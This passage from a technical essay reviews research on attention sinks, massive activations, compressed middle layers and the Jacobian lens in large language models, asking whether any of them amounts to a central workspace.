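If sinks exist because a head can't output nothing, then giving it a way to do so should remove them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to each head:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW)$$

Here $Y$ is the head's output before gating, $X$ is the rescaled residual stream at the current position, $W$ is a learned matrix and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means that each entry of $Y$ is multiplied by its own gate value, so gate values near 0 suppress the head's output. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the gate reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

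Another option is to drop the rule that the weights sum to one. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid applied to each score separately, so all the weights can be small. Li and colleagues kept softmax but rescaled each head's output to a standard size. The table compares the results, where "attention" is the average share of attention on the first token and "heads" is the share of sink heads.

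| Change | Study | Model size | Sinks before and after | Prediction error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on each head | Qiu and colleagues | 15B | 46.7% → 4.8% of attention | perplexity 6.03 → 5.76 |
| Gate on each head | Sun and colleagues | 7B | 46.0% → 4.5% of heads | perplexity 10.1 → 10.0 |
| Sigmoid attention | Gu and colleagues | 60M | 18.2% → 0.4% of heads | loss 3.73 → 3.70 |
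| Sigmoid attention | Gu and colleagues | 1B | 45.1% → 2.5% of heads | loss 3.07 → 3.10 |
| Rescaled head output | Li and colleagues | 152M | largely suppressed | loss 2.78 → 2.74 |

Removing sinks evidently doesn't hurt performance much and may even improve it. The gated 15-billion-parameter model also improved from 58.8% to 60.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Its extra parameters don't explain the improvement in perplexity, because a model with the same number of parameters added as extra heads only reached a perplexity of 5.95. The improvement doesn't show that sinks were harmful, though, since the gate also makes each head's computation more flexible.

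The gated model's advantage was clearest on long texts. Qiu and colleagues extended the context of a smaller pair of models from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens and tested them on RULER, a benchmark for long inputs. At the full length, the gated model scored 58.8 and the standard one 31.7. Before the extension, they scored almost the same at 32,000 tokens, so sinks may matter mainly when a model has to adapt to lengths it was not trained on. Results for sigmoid attention are less consistent. In Li and colleagues' experiments, it removed the sinks but trained more slowly than softmax and ended with a higher loss.

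Experiments that varied the gate support the idea of a missing off switch. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could never close, 45% of attention still went to the first token. With a gate shared by all heads, 30% of attention went there. Sun and colleagues found that gates with fixed settings, which can't respond to the text, left sinks in 41 to 44% of heads. Gu and colleagues tested the sum-to-one rule by keeping the sigmoid but dividing the weights by their total, and sinks returned in 30% of heads.

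A gate can weaken some patterns more than others. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), Kim, Shin and Park point out that a sink gives many positions a share of the same value vector, which creates a common pattern across the text. They measured how much of such patterns remained after the gate in a model with about a billion parameters, after standardizing each coordinate. Patterns closely tied to sinks kept 74% of their strength, compared with 95% for those with little connection to sinks.

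Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained models of about a million parameters and found that gating did not have its published effect. Changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. They conclude that the objective produces sinks and the architecture does not. This goes too far, because changing only the architecture affected sinks in models thousands of times larger. The two findings are consistent if softmax makes a sink the easiest way for an attention head to do nothing, and the training task determines how often doing nothing is useful.

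Sinks are thus common because most developers use the same kind of attention, and they could become rarer if developers change it. Kim and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next uses the gate. Rizwan and colleagues report that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, use a recurrent state instead of softmax attention, and that the other 24 have gates. Kimi K3's developers have published benchmark scores but no measurements of its sinks.

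Attention sinks support only one of the three claims about convergence, which is that training usually produces them in a standard softmax transformer. The broader design of residual stream, attention and MLPs doesn't force them. Their appearance in models from many companies also doesn't count as many independent trials, because those companies all started from the same component.

Models that all form attention sinks may not form them through the same mechanism. Yang and Song found that how token vectors spread across directions begins to change about two to three layers before a sink forms. For each model, they derived an edit from these changes and applied it after a layer's attention step. Compared with random edits of the same size, these edits slightly weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

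### Whether a sink can carry reasoning

A centralized bottleneck needs many components that write to it and many that read from it. Many heads read from a first-token sink, but none can write anything to it about the rest of the text. The first position attends only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on the first token. If that token is a fixed start marker, the vector is the same for a question about spiders as for a passage in Spanish. The sink therefore fails the first of the four conditions, and it makes little sense to ask how many items it can hold.

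Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, massive activations make the vectors of sinks on later tokens, such as periods and line breaks, almost identical once a block has rescaled them. A head that reads these sinks therefore gets nearly the same input each time, even though their positions can attend to the text before them and could in principle hold information from it.

Flexible reasoning doesn't appear to depend on sinks either. Qiu and colleagues' gated model had almost no sinks and still scored higher than the standard model on GSM8K, a set of school math problems (55.3% against 52.9%). Removing the start marker from a model that relies on it severely impairs the model, but the damage isn't selective in the way the fourth condition requires, because the model also gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

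Sinks could still affect a workspace indirectly. The sink's own vector stays the same from prompt to prompt, but the amount of attention each head sends to it varies, and that determines how much the head writes to the residual stream. Sun and colleagues therefore describe sinks as a learned substitute for a gate. Barbero and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers of the Llama 3.1 models used the sink less than heads in other layers did. Other researchers have located workspace-like signals in the middle layers of other models. Lower sink use would fit a region where many heads exchange information, but it doesn't show whether they do so through a shared code. Comparing the workspaces of two models that differ only in whether their heads have gates would show whether a workspace depends on sinks.

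## Massive activations and compressed middle layers

The token that serves as the attention sink usually also carries massive activations, which can be thousands of times larger than typical values. These activations look like a better candidate for a central channel than the sink, because standard measures suggest that the whole residual stream shrinks to about one dimension in the layers where they are present. That would be a very tight bottleneck for a stream with 4,096 coordinates.

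### A sudden rise and a long plateau

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows the first token through Qwen3-4B. Its vector is about as long as those of other tokens until layer 7, where it becomes several hundred times longer. The rescaling before that layer's MLP multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, and the first token's vector is concentrated in the coordinates with the largest factors. The MLP then amplifies this pattern much further and adds the result to the residual stream.

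Sun and colleagues worked out why the MLP responds so strongly in Llama 2 7B. Its MLPs multiply two projections of the input, and in the layer where the spike appears, certain neurons have two projections that respond to almost the same direction. The output in a spiking coordinate $k$ is then roughly

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\tilde h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the rescaled input, $s$ is the trigger direction and $\lambda_k$ is a very large number. Doubling the overlap with $s$ quadruples the output. All the spiking coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together and in fixed proportions. The first token overlaps strongly with $s$ because, with only itself to attend to, it undergoes the same transformation in every prompt. In all seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced a spike when placed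 first.

The spike persists because later blocks only add updates, and in these coordinates the updates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the spike by adding values of about the same size and opposite sign. Llama 2 7B has 64 blocks, counting attention and MLPs separately, and its spike lasts from block 4 to block 62. The "middle layers" in this literature can therefore cover nearly the whole network.

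The rise doesn't always happen in a single layer. Sun and colleagues found that two blocks contribute to it in Qwen2.5 7B, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) found that it happens in several stages in Pythia 410M.

Massive activations appear early in training, by around step 1,000 of 143,000 in the Pythia models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues examined. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) found that they grow, peak and then decline somewhat. The height of the peak depends on weight decay, a training rule that continually shrinks the model's weights. In a model with 51 million parameters, the peak was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so four times as much decay would roughly halve it. Without any decay, the activation was still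 growing when training ended. At 7 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues found that the largest activation was 3,818 with weight decay and 12,275 without it.

McClendon and colleagues' most telling result on convergence comes from three versions of Pythia 410M with different random seeds. All three developed massive activations, but in entirely different coordinates. The three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The choice of coordinates settles early. In the first version, the eventual top three were already the largest at about step 4,000, and their share of the sink vector's squared length grew from 55% at step 16,000 to 99% at the end.

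### What rescaling does to a spike

Rescaling divides a vector by the typical size of its coordinates. For example, two different first tokens might have the four-coordinate vectors (2, −1, 1, 3) and (−1, 2, 3, −2), which point in rather different directions (their cosine is −0.43). Rescaling turns the first vector into (1.03, −0.52, 0.52, 1.55).

Now suppose an MLP adds 1,000 to the first coordinate of both. After rescaling, they are approximately

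$$(2.000,\; -0.002,\; 0.002,\; 0.006) \quad\text{and}\quad (2.000,\; 0.004,\; 0.006,\; -0.004)$$

and their cosine is 0.99998. The differences between the two tokens are still there, but about 250 times fainter, so a block that reads these vectors gets practically the same input from both. The effect is weaker in a wide stream. If 4,096 ordinary coordinates each have a size of about 1, a spike of 3,818 reduces them to about a sixtieth.

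Shi and colleagues observed this constancy in Qwen3-4B, which has no start marker, so different prompts begin with different tokens. After layer 7, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction in every prompt compared. Sun and colleagues describe such a vector as an implicit parameter, a fixed value that the model stores in its activations instead of its weights.

A model can come to depend on a constant. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues zeroed coordinates of the first token before each attention block from layer 7 on. Zeroing the 10% with the largest rescaling factors raised the average score on five benchmarks slightly, from 64.4 to 64.9, while zeroing all the coordinates lowered it to 37.9. But when they fine-tuned the model with all the coordinates zeroed, it scored 62.2, so it could learn to do almost as well without them.

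The model rescales the vector at each position separately, so a spike on the first token shrinks the rest of that token's vector but leaves the vectors at other positions unchanged. Whatever the model has computed at those positions is as readable as before.

### Spikes without sinks and sinks without spikes

Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur on the same token, but neither requires the other. Sun and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed one part of the recipe at a time:

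| Change to the recipe | Sink heads | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard pre-norm) | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra rescaling after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| The same, but rescaling only queries and keys on input | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| A squashing function on each coordinate instead of rescaling | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Gate on each attention channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
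| Loss counted only from position 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

In the second to fourth rows, the spikes are mostly gone but the sinks remain. An extra rescaling step limits how much any block can add to the stream, so huge values can't build up. The squashing function acts on each coordinate separately, so one large value can't dominate the others, and a spike would no longer produce a constant vector. The first token remained a sink anyway, so the model must have given it a recognizable key in another way. In the last row, most of the sinks vanished while the spike grew tenfold.

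Perplexity barely changed throughout, so these models could predict text well without spikes. Pre-norm design makes massive activations likely, but a model with a residual stream, attention and MLPs can work without them.

This leaves the question of why standard training produces them at all. In the forward pass, the length of a vector makes little difference, because each block rescales it anyway. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked for the reason in the backward pass, in which training calculates how each internal value should change to reduce the loss. These corrections, called gradients, travel back along the same attention weights that carried information forward:

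$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

Here $v_s$ is the value vector at position $s$, $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight from position $t$ to position $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output at position $t$. If 1,000 positions each have an attention weight of 80% on the first token, its value vector receives 80% of each position's gradient. In pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families and in models that Chen and colleagues trained, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

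Rescaling can reduce this pressure because it divides the gradient by roughly the size of the vector. A vector 100 times larger passes back about a hundredth of the gradient, so a massive activation would protect the earlier layers from the pile-up.

If this is right, weakening the gradient by other means should shrink the spike but not the sink. Chen and colleagues tested this with a modification called V-scale, which multiplies each value vector by

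$$\phi(r) = \frac{r}{r + C}$$

where $r$ is the vector's squared length and $C$ is a learned constant. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so V-scale cuts their gradients sharply, while longer vectors pass through almost unchanged. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the gradient at the first token fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. The sinks remained strong and the massive activations shrank markedly, and the same happened at 1 billion parameters.

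V-scale also changes the forward pass, since it shortens value vectors. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a control model in which they scaled only the gradients, and the spikes shrank in that model too. This is strong evidence that gradients influence the size of massive activations. The loss of the spikes did no obvious harm. The 1-billion-parameter V-scale model did about as well as the standard model on ordinary benchmarks, and it scored 62% against the standard model's 48% at finding one of several facts in a text of 8,192 tokens.

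McClendon and colleagues add that the protection comes from the whole vector. When they deleted large coordinates one at a time in their small model, the gradient rose in proportion to the drop in the vector's overall size, whichever coordinate they deleted.

The gradient account doesn't easily explain the last row of the table, though. The model in that row has far fewer sink heads, but its spikes are ten times as large. If spikes exist to relieve pressure from sinks, they should be smaller. Sink pressure is probably one of several causes.

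In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) argues that models need these values. He split the residual stream into a scratch stream, which blocks can overwrite, and a protected stream, which they can only add to and which alone feeds the unembedding. If spikes arose because one stream has to hold both intermediate work and the answer, the protected stream should have stayed free of them. But in a model with 290 million parameters, it developed an outlier, concentrated on the first token, that was about 7 times the size of a median coordinate, compared with 28 times in a standard model.

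This is weak evidence that the model needs the outlier. The outlier may have been copied from the scratch stream, since it was in the same coordinate in both streams and the map that feeds the protected stream from the scratch stream initially copies everything. Vemula also trained a model that normalizes queries and keys. It had a similarly small outlier with no concentration on the first token, and predicted text about equally well.

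### How one vector makes a whole layer look compressed

To measure how many dimensions a layer uses, researchers stack the vectors of all the tokens in a text into a matrix and find the perpendicular directions that account for most of their squared length. If direction $j$ accounts for a share $p_j$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of dimensions. It equals 1 if one direction accounts for everything, and 50 if 50 directions contribute equally.

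Suppose a text has 100 tokens whose vectors are all perpendicular and have length 1. The effective dimension is then 100, the highest possible value. If the first vector becomes 1,000 times longer, its squared length is 1,000,000, while the squared lengths of the other 99 add up to 99. One direction then accounts for 99.99% of the total, and the effective dimension drops to about 1.001, even though the other 99 vectors have not changed. Without the first token, the effective dimension is 99.

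Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved a general version of this. If $c$ is the squared length of the first vector divided by the total for all the others, and $\alpha$ measures how closely the others align with it, from 0 to 1, then

$$p_1 \ge \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}$$

In the example, $c$ is about 10,100 and $\alpha$ is 0, which gives the same 99.99%. This follows from arithmetic alone, whatever the model is doing.

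It also describes real models well. In six models with up to 8 billion parameters, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that entropy dropped in the same layers in which the first token's vector grew, with an average correlation of −0.9 between the two changes. When they removed the first MLP's output at the start marker in LLaMA3 8B, the spike didn't form, and normalized entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. In Gemma 7B, the start marker's vector is long from the outset, and early layers create the same imbalance by shortening the vectors of all the other tokens.

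These experiments show that massive activations cause the low measurements, but they don't show that the other tokens hold less information. The most useful check comes from Delisle and Tan (2026), who found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Llama-3.1-8B, that share fell from 97% to 3% when they left out the first position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it stayed at 99.7%, probably because that model also has massive activations at later positions.

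This may also explain why published figures disagree so much. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the middle layers of LLaMA3 8B are close to one-dimensional, whereas *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that it takes hundreds of directions to account for most of the same model's variance at every depth. The second study found no activation above about 40 in that model, which suggests that the study did not include the start marker.

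The content outside the dominant direction is far from low-dimensional. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. With 64 features active at a time, the autoencoders left 12 to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, and the 64 largest fixed directions left more unexplained. Because the dominant direction accounts for nearly all the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of that model's total variance even though it missed a third of the variance outside that direction. Any workspace has to be outside the dominant direction, since that direction is nearly constant.

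Spikes don't account for every sign of redundancy in the middle layers. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) measured how much representations change from layer to layer. In sixteen models, the result stayed below the study's reference level even after the researchers removed the leading direction or scaled all token vectors to the same length. However, the values for networks with random weights differed from those for trained ones by at most 0.018, as a fraction of depth. Much of this redundancy therefore seems to come from the residual design, in which each layer adds only a little, rather than from training.

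### Does the compressed stage do any work?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that early layers mix information between tokens, layers from about 20 to 85% of the network's depth compress it, and late layers expand it again to choose the next word. Classifiers trained on the internal vectors did best at 25 to 75% of the depth, which fits the idea that compression keeps the gist and discards the rest. But when the researchers read answers to multiple-choice questions directly from intermediate layers, accuracy hardly improved until 40 to 60% of the depth. They conclude that reasoning needs more capacity than the compressed states provide. In a workspace, reasoning would depend on the limited channel, so their account gives little support to the idea that the compressed layers form a workspace.

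*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) also casts doubt on the idea that compression extracts meaning. In layers near the lowest entropy, the internal vectors represented meaning poorly and depended heavily on which words two texts shared. They separated meanings cleanly only in later layers, after entropy had started to rise. If compression extracted meaning, the most compressed layer should have been among the best at representing it.

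*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) makes the best case for a working bottleneck. It measures how the vectors at different token positions vary together in 14 models from four families, on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. In every model, the effective dimension fell to a minimum in the middle layers and rose again later, when the vectors of the answer options began to interact. This pattern was absent at the start of training. However, a massive activation on one token would produce the same minimum, because the main measure doesn't adjust for vector length.

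Eliasof also intervened at a chosen layer, keeping only the strongest quarter or half of the patterns across token positions and deleting the rest. This disrupted the later comparison of answers more when done near the minimum than when done three layers earlier or later. He takes this as evidence that the compressed stage contributes to the comparison. But if the few dominant patterns carried what the comparison needs, deleting the weak ones should do the least harm where the dominant ones are strongest. The greater harm there may instead mean that the important information was in the weak patterns, which contribute little to the measure of compression.

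A real bottleneck can even make a model look less compressed. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) describes a design with narrower middle layers. Normalized entropy fell almost to zero in the middle layers of a standard constant-width model, but the narrower design avoided this collapse.

Low measured dimension can thus occur without limited capacity, and vice versa. Suppose a channel holds one word at a time, from a set of 1,000 words with perpendicular directions. Its capacity is only about 10 bits, but if it uses all 1,000 directions equally over many texts, its measured dimension is 1,000. The stream with one giant vector has a measured dimension of about 1, but its other positions have room for thousands of bits.

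Like the attention sink, a massive activation fails as a centralized bottleneck because its content hardly changes with the prompt. Removing it also impairs more than reasoning. Vemula cites earlier work in which setting just the few largest values to zero made the whole model collapse, on routine prediction as much as on tasks that require reasoning.

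## How the Jacobian lens picks out output-related directions

With attention sinks and massive activations ruled out, the remaining candidate for a central channel is a workspace of signals linked to words. These signals do change with the prompt. For example, "spider" appears for a question about webs, and "Spanish" for a Spanish passage. Researchers observe them almost entirely with one tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, so any claim about the workspace depends on which signals the lens can detect.

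### From a small push to a list of words

An older tool, the logit lens, reads an intermediate vector as if it were already the final one:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's last rescaling step. The result is the prediction the model would make if every block after layer $\ell$ added nothing. The logit lens works well near the output but badly further away, because later layers also change what each direction represents. When *J-Space* applied the logit lens to the spider prompt in Gemma 3 4B, lower layers gave "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" appeared only after layer 26, whereas the J-lens showed it at layer 21.

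The J-lens replaces the assumption that later layers add nothing with an estimate of what they do on average. Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The final vector then changes at that position and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. If $\delta$ is small enough, the change is roughly proportional to it:

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

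The matrix in front of $\delta$ is called a Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final vector per unit of change in one coordinate of the earlier vector. For a stream with 4,096 coordinates, the matrix has about 16.8 million entries.

Every text and every pair of positions has its own Jacobian. The J-lens averages them over many texts $x$ and all pairs in which the target comes no earlier than the source, then applies the unembedding:

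$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Researchers compute $J_\ell$ once for each layer of a model. They can then turn any vector from that layer into a ranked list of words with one matrix multiplication and the usual output steps.

Averaging over later positions lets the lens pick up concepts that the model will use only later. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Michael Jordan", but it may well come up within a sentence or two. Averaging over texts removes what is specific to each text. *U-Space* (2026) describes what remains as the model's general disposition to say a word, rather than the word's role in a particular prompt.

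It is unclear how much the later positions contribute. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reports that in Anthropic's comparison, lenses with a single target position did only slightly better than the logit lens. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found a smaller loss from leaving out the later positions in Qwen3-8B. They counted the combinations of layer and position at which an expected intermediate concept was among the top ten words. The full lens averaged 18.7 per prompt, and a lens that used only each position's effect on itself averaged 17.1.

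According to the review, the lens works almost as well with ten texts as with a thousand, and even one gives respectable results. A single text of 128 tokens contains 8,256 pairs of positions to average over.

### Average slopes and fitted lines

A third tool, the tuned lens, also inserts a matrix before the unembedding, but trains that matrix to predict the model's final output. *J-Space* reports that Anthropic found the tuned lens can skip the unspoken intermediate steps that matter most for the workspace question.

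*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests why the Jacobian lens picks out output-related directions. If a model currently represents basketball, the best prediction of its final state includes whatever later layers will compute from that representation. The Jacobian instead measures the effect of strengthening the representation very slightly, which is too small a change to set off new computations.

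This explanation holds only for later neurons that are inactive, since an active neuron passes on small changes. Suppose a later neuron computes "eight" from the strength $s$ of "spider" as $\max(0, s - 0.5)$. In 99% of positions $s$ is 0, and in the rest it is 1. The output rises from 0 to 0.5 between those values, so the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.5. The average Jacobian is only 0.01, because the neuron's slope is 1 in the 1% of positions where it is active and 0 elsewhere. The fitted line therefore translates part of "spider" into "eight", while the average Jacobian leaves it almost entirely as "spider".

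Yan and colleagues nevertheless interpret the J-lens as an approximation to a fitted line. If $y$ is the average of the final vectors from a given position onwards, the matrix that best predicts $y$ from the intermediate vector $h$ is

$$W^* = \mathrm{Cov}(y,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

A theorem by Charles Stein implies that the average Jacobian equals $W^*$ exactly when $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Otherwise, the two can differ by a large factor. For the spider neuron, the values are 0.5 and 0.01, a factor of 50.

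Real activations are not close to Gaussian. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection, citing heavy tails and massive activations. Yan and colleagues treat the mismatch as one source of error and the fitting of a straight line to a curved relationship as another. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output, which may explain why J-lens readouts are noisy in early layers. But if the least-squares account were accurate in the middle layers, the J-lens should behave much like a tuned lens trained on future outputs, and its advantage would have to come entirely from later positions.

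Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs has most of the effect. Some of these pairs connect a position to itself or a close neighbor, and others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average count of intermediate concepts from 18.7 to 22.1, while keeping only 1% lowered it to 16.5. The 20% filter made almost no difference on questions that take several factual steps (16.4 against 16.6), so the gain came from other tasks, such as translation and arithmetic.

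### J-lens vectors and two meanings of J-space

The lens can also run backwards, from a word to a direction. If $u_w$ is the unembedding vector of token $w$, its J-lens vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_w = J_\ell^{\top} u_w$$

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) describes a word's Jacobian lens vector as the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, at the current position or later. Every token in the vocabulary has one such vector at every layer. Apart from details of the final rescaling, a word ranks high in the readout if the activation has a large inner product with the word's vector.

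A model with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens has about 32 times as many J-lens vectors as dimensions. Weighted sums of these vectors can produce almost any activation in countless ways, so finding such a sum for a given activation would be uninformative. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) therefore limits the size of the sum, defining J-space as the set of vectors that exactly equal a weighted sum of at most 25 J-lens vectors, with no negative weights.

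J-space is not a vector space, because adding two of its members can produce a vector that needs 50 J-lens vectors, too many for it to belong to the set. Real activations are rarely in the set, so researchers look for the closest member and call it the activation's J-space component.

Murphy and Brostow use "J-space" differently, for the arrangement of all the J-lens vectors in a model. That arrangement determines, for example, whether "dog" is closer to "wolf" than to "table". It is fixed for a given model, whereas an activation's J-space component changes with every prompt. Two models could have the same arrangement and still differ in how many words are active at once, so a shared arrangement doesn't establish a shared bottleneck.

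The number 25 comes partly from measurement. In *J-Space*, Anthropic's researchers kept adding J-lens vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction did. In Claude's middle layers, the median number leveled off at about 25. This measurement is some evidence of limited capacity, but the cap in the definition isn't, because it would apply to any model.

### Large, steady and consistent effects

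Ostrow and colleagues asked which directions survive the averaging. Write $K_{c,\tau}$ for the Jacobian from a position in context $c$ to the final layer $\tau$ tokens later, and $v$ for a direction of length 1. They define three quantities:

$$a(v) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|, \qquad \rho_\tau(v) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}\|K_{c,\tau}v\|}, \qquad \rho_c(v) = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}K_{c,\tau}v\|}{\mathbb{E}_c\|\mathbb{E}_\tau K_{c,\tau}v\|}$$

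The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the effect on the final layer. Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, measures whether the effect stays the same from one later token to the next, and context coherence, $\rho_c$, whether it stays the same from text to text. Both range from 0 to 1. When the three are multiplied, the denominators cancel:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

Suppose that direction A has an effect of size 2 and scores 0.9 on both lag coherence and context coherence. Multiplying the three numbers gives 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62. Direction B has an effect of size 5, but at a quarter of the later tokens it pushes the output the opposite way. Its net effect within a text is (3 × 5 − 5)/4 = 2.5, which is half the full size, so its lag coherence is 0.5. If this net effect points one way in 65% of texts and the opposite way in 35%, its context coherence is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3, and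 the product is 5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. The lens therefore gives A more than twice the weight of B, although B has a larger effect on the output in every text.

For example, averaging preserves the effect of a document's topic, which influences many later words in a similar way. It largely cancels the effect of the current word's part of speech, which differs at each step.

The strongest directions of $J_\ell$ are those with the largest products. Each word's J-lens vector is a mixture of these directions, weighted by their products and by how closely their effect on the output matches the word's unembedding vector.

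The product formula follows from the definitions, so it holds for any network. Experiments are needed to show whether the top directions score well on all three factors, and whether they still do so on new text. Ostrow and colleagues tested this at one middle layer in each of four models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B. They fitted lenses to 512 Wikipedia articles and measured the top 50 directions on news, dialogues, poems, contracts and recipes. In every model, all three factors declined steadily from the first direction to the last, and the J-lens directions were more coherent than random ones. Directions chosen for high variance were far less ordered, although in Qwen3-14B they matched the J-lens directions in magnitude after the fifth direction.

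A second set of tests used a small transformer with two layers and 128 dimensions, trained on sequences from hidden Markov models. In these models, variables change over time according to fixed probabilities, and the observer sees them only occasionally. Each sequence had three hidden variables, and the transformer had to track all three to predict the next token.

In one experiment, three variables kept their values for an average of 5, 10 and 20 steps before jumping to a random value. The lens ranked them in that order in every training run. In another, the variables moved around a ring of eight positions. One stayed put, one moved two places per step, and one moved four places, to the opposite side of the ring. The last variable's effect reverses with every token, so it cancels in the average. The lens again ranked the variables as the theory predicted, with one exception in one layer.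 The transformer predicted tokens about as well as is mathematically possible, so it was tracking all three variables. A model can therefore be using a variable that the J-lens ranks low.

Context coherence matched the theory less well. Ostrow and colleagues made the meaning of one variable's signal flip at random, depending on a separate cue. Under the theory, that variable's context coherence should have been zero, but in the transformer it was much higher. The researchers suggest that transformers may tend to turn context-dependent information into a form that is the same in every context. If large models do this too, it would help explain why they develop a common code, but the evidence so far comes from a very small network.

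### Little variance, large effect

J-lens directions strongly influence a model's output but account for little of the variation in its activations. This is possible because the lens measures how much a push of length 1 along a direction would change the output, while variance measures how far activations actually move along that direction.

Ostrow and colleagues prove with a two-dimensional example that whether the lens keeps a direction can be entirely unrelated to how much of the activations' variance lies along it. The first direction has a consistent effect on the output, while the effect of the second changes sign from token to token and from text to text, so the lens keeps only the first. If activations have a variance of $\beta$ along the first direction and 1 along the second, the first accounts for $\beta/(1+\beta)$ of the total. That share is 9% when $\beta = 0.1$ and 91% when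 $\beta = 10$, but the lens is the same in both cases.

*J-Space* reports that in the layers measured in Claude, about 25 J-lens vectors reconstruct at most roughly 10% more of the variance than random directions do. The theory allows such a low figure but doesn't predict it, since it would equally allow 90%.

### What the averaging guarantees

A global workspace should contain items that many processes can use, that last for a while, and that the model can put into words. The main objection to the workspace interpretation is that the J-lens selects for these properties. It averages over texts, which favors directions with the same effect in many contexts, and over positions, which favors lasting effects. It also uses the unembedding to tie each direction to a word. Any network with a residual stream and an unembedding has a J-lens vector for every word, even before training. Finding that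 the top directions are broadly usable therefore does not show that the network has a workspace.

Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the workspace exists, but they show how the lens's selection of directions could account for one of Anthropic's results. When Claude had to concentrate on one subject while solving a problem about another, the lens showed the first subject. Averaging over positions preserves a concept that stays active at every token.

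The lens's selection of directions may also contribute to the Spanish example, in which replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed what Claude said about a passage but not the language it wrote in. A signal that keeps prose in Spanish has to favor a different word at each position, so much of its effect would cancel in the lens's average, while a signal for naming the language favors the word "Spanish" every time. The experiment shows that Claude represents the language in at least two ways. But the lens may have found only the representation used to name the language because of how it works. If so, the fact that Claude kept writing fluent Spanish is weak evidence about whether routine processing bypasses a workspace.

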